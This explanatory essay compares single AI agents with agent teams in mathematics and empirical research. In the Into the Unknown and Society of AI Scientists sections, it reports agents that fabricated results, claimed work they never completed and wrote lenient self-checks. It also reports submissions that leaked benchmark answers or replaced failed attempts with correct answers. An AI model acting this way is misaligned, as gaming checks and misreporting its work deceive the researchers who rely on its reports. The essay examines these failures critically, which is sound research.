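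Kim and colleagues also propose, as a rule of thumb, that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The rule held for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark in the two sets of tasks that involved software and the command line. But the statistical support is weak, because there were only six benchmarks and results from the same benchmark tend to be similar. After correcting for this, the researchers could describe the link between single-agent success and the benefit of extra agents only as "directional". A related result survived the correction, but it shows mainly that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easier for teams.

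The office tasks don't fit the rule either. A single agent succeeded on 62.9% of them, already above the 45% threshold, yet agents that debated as equals succeeded on 66.4%. Whether the work divides into separate parts seems a better guide than the threshold.

Kim and colleagues' "independent" teams succeeded on only 17.0% of the crafting tasks. Their outputs were joined together, without a vote or a scoring program to pick the best. This result is therefore weak evidence about best@k, where a verifier picks the best output.

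### Open problems that one agent solved

Benchmark questions have known answers, so they are an imperfect guide to research. Single agents have also had many successes on open problems. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results from an unreleased model that solve open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science or make substantial progress on them. The company says almost all came from one agent and one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), which quotes Scientific American. The results include a solution to the Kakeya conjecture in four dimensions. A month earlier, OpenAI had used roughly 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes.

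The 372 results show that many open problems don't require a team. But OpenAI counted only successes, so the results don't show how often a single agent succeeds. A 50% success rate would mean the agent failed on 372 other problems, while a 2% rate would mean it failed on more than 18,000, many of which teams might have solved.

OpenAI published ten results in August. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* estimates that the tokens needed to find solutions "to these problems" would cost roughly $2,000 at the public price of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The wording could mean $2,000 for all ten or for each. Willison (2026) reads it as less than $2,000 each, which would put the total under $20,000. Either total is far below the cost of the Navier–Stokes run, but OpenAI's announcement does not specify whether a single agent found each solution.

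The figure leaves out the later work, in which people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help and the model wrote the proofs in Lean. It also leaves out failed attempts, which raise the real cost of each solution, as they did for AlphaProof Nexus. OpenAI has not disclosed how many attempts failed. Willison adds that OpenAI did not publish its prompts.

Choosing the problem is also part of the work. OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* explains that the disproof of the unit distance conjecture came from testing a model on a collection of Erdős problems. The model found the proof without a team, but only because people had tried it on many questions. One of the August results was that non-sofic groups exist. These are groups that finite permutations cannot approximate. thezvi quotes a report that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, both already public, then proved this in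 ordinary chats. Apparently, those models could have solved the problem earlier if someone had given it to them.

It is unclear whether OpenAI used one agent or many for its October proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus, or its November proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. Neither proof can count as evidence for or against teams until OpenAI describes how it found them.

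### Do more agents add ability or only speed?

Naam (2026) argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that extra agents mainly help a model solve many problems sooner, but do much less to help it solve harder ones. Naam disputes the idea that millions of AI researchers working in parallel could set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster.

Naam compares the gains from adding agents in real experiments with the gains that forecasts of an intelligence explosion assume, measuring both in multiples of the gain from one agent to ten. Up to 100 agents, the experimental gains are far below the assumed ones. The two differ by orders of magnitude when the curves are extended to a billion agents, but that extrapolates over a ten-million-fold increase in the number of agents, and Naam acknowledges that there is less experimental data than one would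 want.

Noah Smith, who published the essay on the blog Noahpinion, finds the argument interesting but is unsure how much it matters. The underlying models keep improving quickly, with or without large teams.

For independent agents, the mathematics mostly supports Naam. The best of ten agents is expected to score 1.54 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a billion about 6.1, only four times as much. But a modest gain in score can decide whether a problem gets solved. If each agent has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a proof, ten agents will almost certainly fail, while a million have a 63% chance of finding one. Diminishing returns matter less when a proof checker can pick out a correct proof and someone is willing to pay for a million attempts.

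The speedup from adding agents is also limited. If a tenth of a project has to happen in a fixed order and the rest divides perfectly, ten agents can finish it about five times as fast as one, and no number of agents can do it more than ten times as fast.

Communication can change these curves. In Park and colleagues' games, it helped teams of five more than teams of three. Some of the benefit was in ability rather than speed, because communicating teams of five usually solved one game that independent agents never solved.

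This is a counterexample to the claim that extra agents add only speed, but it is weak evidence against the claim that returns diminish. It covers only two team sizes, and returns can rise from three agents to five and still fall in larger teams, as Wang and colleagues' teams of 100 suggest. In Kim and colleagues' tests on teams of up to nine, performance with Gemini 2.0 Flash peaked at seven agents, and debating teams that ran the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked earlier.

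Token use is also a reason to limit team size. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a study of agents that build web applications, each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight and more in larger teams. On this evidence, teams of more than about ten need either a task that divides unusually well or a better way to communicate.

### How a stronger model can replace a team

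A new model can often solve alone problems that the previous model could solve only in a team. GPT-6 Astra's later scores on ARC-AGI-3 are an example, and Tsoukalas and colleagues expect something similar for AlphaProof Nexus. Someone with one problem to solve may therefore do better to wait a few months for a new model than to build a team.

This doesn't mean that a team of the new model would be useless. Suppose an old model and a new one each try two problems, alone and in a team:

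| | One agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Easier problem, old model | 2% | 50% |
| Easier problem, new model | 95% | 99% |
| Harder problem, old model | 0% | 0% |
| Harder problem, new model | 2% | 50% |

With the new model, the team's advantage shrinks from 48 percentage points to 4 on the easier problem and grows from 0 to 48 on the harder one. A researcher who keeps using only the easier problem will wrongly conclude that teams have become obsolete.

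The numbers in this table are invented. Real results are mixed. In the third batch of First Proof, ProofCouncil did better than GPT-6 Astra alone but cost about 52 times as much, while MerLean did worse than GPT-6 Astra alone.

A team does not necessarily beat a single agent that has room to improve, either. When Tran and Kiela tested a series of Gemini models without a limit on thinking tokens, better models raised the scores of both the single agent and the team whose workers took turns, but the team never gained a consistent lead. In the tests with a limit, Gemini 2.5 Pro still missed more than half of the harder questions, so the single agent had room to improve. Even with a stronger model, a team also needs a task on which its members can share verified progress. The best place to look for a team advantage is among problems that the newest model still fails to solve alone.

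## Empirical research, where no checker settles the answer

Experimental science has many problems that the newest models still fail to solve alone. But it usually lacks a score that confirms each improvement so that other agents can build on it, which is what helped Park and colleagues' teams most. A program can check that a reported accuracy matches a saved output file, but not whether the experiment tested the right hypothesis or whether the answer matters. Agents have to judge those questions themselves, and a team may accept a claim only because its members agree on it.

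As with critics that review proofs, agreement among agents is good evidence only if they make different mistakes. If five copies of a model always reach the same verdict, their unanimous vote provides no more evidence than one copy's verdict.

### What single agents produce

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested single agents on 15 open questions in computational science. The questions came from ten scientists, most of them with ties to US national laboratories, who proposed follow-ups to their own papers and listed the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. One question was how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, the full list of conditions, internet access and no time limit. If an agent stopped too early, the researchers restarted it, for up to five rounds.

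Nine agents wrote 135 papers, and none met all the conditions. For each category, the table shows how many papers met all its criteria and, in brackets, how many met at least 90% of them.

| Agent | Integrity | Completeness | The scientist's standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (15 papers) | 11 (13) | 1 (8) | 0 (4) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (15 papers) | 6 (9) | 0 (1) | 0 (3) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (15 papers) | 4 (9) | 0 (4) | 0 (3) |
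| The other six agents (90 papers) | 0 (0) | 0 (2) | 0 (2) |

*Beyond fabrication* (2026), a later study of the same papers, explains that integrity covers questions such as whether reported values trace to recorded outputs and whether the code matches the described method. 114 papers failed this check. Of these, 90 had code that did not match the paper, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had never completed.

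The zero is partly due to strict grading. Nearly all the papers (128) lacked some required file or record, such as a timestamped plan written before the experiments. But 83 also missed the scientific targets, and even at the 90% threshold GPT-6 Astra met the scientists' standard on only four questions. GPT-6 Astra also judged the papers, so its lead over the other agents may partly reflect a bias towards its own work.

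Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 runs and found that the agents had checked their own work too leniently in 58 of them. In one run, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four variants of a method at two settings, but its launch script included only one setting. The agent then wrote a checking program that took its list of experiments from the launch script instead of the plan. The program counted 41 of 41 experiments as complete, and the agent never noticed that four were missing.

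In 34 of the 64 runs, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement but reported the shortfall instead of trying another approach. More time didn't seem to help, since each agent's longer runs earned no better marks than its shorter ones. However, the harder questions may also have taken longer.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found similar weaknesses using human graders. They took the research questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model credits and additional money for computing. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

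The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed ideas close to those of the original authors, but they dismissed the ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half their credits unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues had told these agents to send drafts to a second agent and to outside AI review tools. Over dozens of rounds, the agents' own reviewing process never recommended acceptance, and the AI reviews raised many of the objections that the human graders made later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of starting again, so the accurate criticism was of little use.

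Nearly all of these failures recurred in a run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. Still, two questions are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question.

Neither study compared these agents with teams, and the studies of research teams use other tasks, so it is unknown whether a team would have done better. Du and Chung's test of the Station comes closest to testing this, but it measured rediscovery of known findings and had no ordinary single agent as a baseline.

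### A society of 936 agents

The largest experiment on agents doing empirical research together is *A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint released on November 19, 2026. Samuel Schmidgall, Rehaan Ahmad and 41 co-authors wrote it, according to *No. 036* (Torres, 2026). Schmidgall had worked on the idea before in *AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025), which let groups of agents upload reports to a shared server and retrieve one another's.

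*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a study that grew from one laboratory to five and then to 35 over twelve weeks. Each laboratory was a group of agents with a human operator. The operators provided hardware, set budgets and chose research topics, but were supposed to leave the coding, debugging and editing to the agents. About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. The agents posted their studies to a shared preprint server and talked in 229 chat rooms they had created.

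Most of the experiments trained or examined language models that anyone can download, with at most 14 billion parameters. The agents could therefore test a result by running its code again, which partly substituted for a checker. They also kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files they came from.

The society was more a research community than a team. Its 936 agents wrote 936 studies and exchanged about 9,500 messages, roughly ten per agent over twelve weeks. Nobody ran the same agents without the server and the chat, so the experiment shows how a community of agents behaves but not whether communication improved its research.

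Some of that behaviour was better than is usual among human scientists. About a third of the first laboratory's 62 agents publicly corrected themselves before their studies came out, making 32 corrections in total, often within hours of announcing a result. Agents cited negative results as often as positive ones once both earned equal credit. Only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. Agents also audited headline findings by recalculating them from the saved files, and they reproduced every claim they tested.

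This record seems at odds with *Into the Unknown*, where most papers contained numbers that contradicted the evidence. The ledger probably helped, since it made such errors easy to find. The society's agents also had more freedom to narrow a question to one they could answer. Lee and colleagues counted such narrowing as a failure, because their scientists had fixed the question in advance.

### Reviewers that read and reviewers that run the code

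In the final week, one laboratory founded the Journal of Agent Research, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or about four cents each. During a credit outage, the referees had to pause, and the agent that served as editor read the code of three waiting submissions instead. Within 15 minutes, it had found a serious problem in each:

- One program for checking answers looked them up in the answer key.
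- A prompt gave the model the functions that it was supposed to discover.
- A script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

Less than two minutes after the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that the benchmark's answers had leaked into it, and withdrew it. Without the leak, the submission's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

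Referees that read only the text did much worse. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. The editor concluded that these referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". In a separate test, all 21 versions of a text-only judge failed a basic check that used papers with scrambled words.

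A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the submitted data. Of the 156 criticisms the referees had called major, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. The referees' ratings were therefore somewhat informative, but someone who relied on them without running the scripts would have rejected the conclusion in 79 cases where it held up and accepted it in 24 where it did not.

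Because many agents ran on related models, they also shared blind spots. Torres notes a similar problem in a protein design contest, where one team's separate reviewer agent helped but shared some assumptions with the agents it reviewed. MoltJournal, another preprint server for agents, tries to reduce this problem by choosing reviewers from different model families where possible.

Running the code doesn't settle what a result means, and the agents were weakest at interpretation. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% wrongly treated this as proof of no effect. A small experiment can easily miss a real effect. If a new method raises the success rate from 50% to 60%, a comparison with 20 trials of each method will fail to find a significant difference about nine times out of ten. Agents also mistook technical faults for discoveries. In one case, they plotted thousands of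 errors caused by a limit on requests and described the pattern as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

### How the study measured novelty

The researchers compared 202 of the agents' studies with 202 human preprints from the same months. Two Gemini models scored each paper on a ten-point scale without being told who wrote it. The agents' papers scored about two points higher on experimental rigour and on matching claims to evidence. The human papers scored 0.39 points higher on novelty and 0.30 points higher on significance.

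Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) describes the agents' research as more rigorous than human work. But the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which followed a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human preprints.

These scores deserve little weight in either direction, because the judges read only the text. Automated judges may also overrate the novelty of AI-generated ideas. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), two models rated hypotheses from humans and from AI, and scored the AI hypotheses 18% and 53% higher for novelty. That doesn't show which hypotheses were more original. But if the Gemini judges overrated the novelty of the agents' ideas, the agents' true shortfall was larger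 than 0.39 points.

In a second comparison, the researchers examined what the papers contributed. The agents' most popular subject was continual learning, the study of how a model can learn new things without forgetting old ones. The researchers compared 125 agent studies on it with 166 human papers from major conferences.

| Share of papers that… | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem | 20% | 90% |
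| proposed a fix that beat the strongest baseline | 11% | 76% |

Most of the agent studies instead diagnosed a problem in a test environment the agents had built, and stopped there. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because conferences selected the human papers partly for novelty, and nobody filtered the agents' studies that way. A fairer comparison would use unselected human preprints or only the agents' best work. Still, selection probably doesn't explain all of the gap between 20% and 90%.

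More contact between the agents might not have produced more ideas. The chains of citations, in which one study builds on another, were not longer than expected by chance. In controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores converged on an early high-scoring approach instead of exploring others. Sharing verified progress helped the teams in Park and colleagues' study, but those teams had instructions to keep their approaches different.

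### The search for a CRISPR-like enzyme system

Anthropic used a similar number of agents on one biology question. Its September 23 announcement, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), describes a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, from viruses that infect bacteria. The enzyme occurs together with an array of repeated DNA sequences. CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing, also first drew attention as a strange pattern of repeats.

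About 950 Claude agents searched DNA data for 21 hours and used 210 million tokens, or roughly 220,000 per agent. How much people contributed depends on the stage counted. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), Anthropic's technical report describes agents searching without human intervention and then writing reports for human reviewers. In the next stage, the scientists directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code. According to the announcement, the scientists contributed only the first prompt and the laboratory work, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely".

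Anyone with the DNA sequences can confirm that the repeats are there, but it is much harder to determine whether they matter. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, notes that Anthropic's own experts don't know what the system does. According to the technical report, they have not shown that the enzyme is active. The resemblance to CRISPR is therefore in the layout, which is little evidence of whether the system will be useful.

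The discovery's novelty is also disputed. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports an objection from Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a researcher at the University of Copenhagen. Mestre's team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year, but had not yet published. The team had also used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished findings with it. Mestre was concerned that Anthropic had used this information to train later models. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, said that many researchers knew about such systems.

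Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication on the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts, and that its biology team had no access to them. It had already acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the reverse transcriptase itself. Both sides could be right, since specialists can know about an unpublished finding. No public evidence shows that the Copenhagen team's work reached the agents.

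If it did not, Mestre's objection indirectly suggests that the agents have good judgement, because out of a huge amount of data they picked something that specialists had independently considered worth years of work. It is weaker evidence for teamwork, because a database is easy to divide and 950 agents may just have finished sooner than one would have. To find out whether communication mattered, Anthropic would have to repeat the search with agents that never see one another's results.

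### Diffusion of responsibility

When several people witness an emergency, each may assume that someone else will act, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in teams of Claude agents that built software.

In the main experiment, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500, but a missed case is fatal. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Treating 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95% target, and discharging everyone else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The experiment therefore measured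 which goal the agents gave up.

One experiment compared a single agent with a team in which a manager split the program into eight parts and gave each to a different agent. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and at most 5 for two weaker models. Stronger models didn't have larger gaps on every task. On a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models.

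The logs suggest why the teams did worse. Even with nine agents, a Mythos Preview team was less likely than a single agent to test the complete program, to discover that it missed patients, and to try to fix the problem once it was found. Agents stayed within their own parts and ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to someone else. On the sepsis task, a single agent beat the team by an average of 24 percentage points, but by only 4 points among runs that matched on testing, discovery and attempted fixes.

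This is strong evidence for the explanation but not proof, because agents that test more may also be more careful in other ways. On the recommender task, these behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7. The behaviours were labelled from the logs by another Claude model that had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its labels.

Srinivasan and colleagues tried several remedies:

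| Change to the team | Result on the sepsis task |
|---|---|
| Agents review one another's parts, with or without a focus on safety | no reliable improvement |
| Group chat | partial improvement with Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview |
| The manager writes a safety document for the whole program | modest and inconsistent improvement |
| One agent becomes safety lead and may change any part | effective with three models, uneven with two |
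| Safety lead and safety document together | back to the single-agent range with all five models |

The safety lead made the team test and repair the whole program more often, while the document apparently made agents more cautious about their own parts. Using both was also the most reliable remedy on the recommender task, although it closed only part of the gap with Opus 4.6.

### Responsibility in a research team

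A research team that gives the data, the experiments and the analysis to different agents could have the same problem. Each part might pass its review while nobody checks whether the final claim follows from the raw data. The team could make one agent responsible for the main claim, as a safety lead is for safety. That agent would rerun the whole analysis, compare the finished experiments with the original plan and have the authority to change anything. Such an agent might have noticed the four experiments that Claude Fable 5 never ran.

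Srinivasan and colleagues measured which of two goals a team favoured, not whether it discovered anything. Their tasks were software and consulting proposals, and all their agents ran on Claude.

A more basic reason for doubt is that the best remedies brought teams back to roughly the level of a single agent, which is still low in research. The agents in *Into the Unknown* already had something like both remedies, since each was responsible for the whole paper and had a written list of what the paper had to contain, yet most failed the integrity check. A lead agent that runs on the same model may be just as lenient, and may respond to a fatal objection by adding a caveat, as did the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested.

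Lee and colleagues' 15 questions would be a good test because the scientists' conditions already exist. One could give the same total budget to a single agent, to several independent agents with a reviewer that runs their code and picks the best paper, and to a team with a lead responsible for the result. A model that took no part in the research should grade the results, and the scientists should check a sample of its grades.
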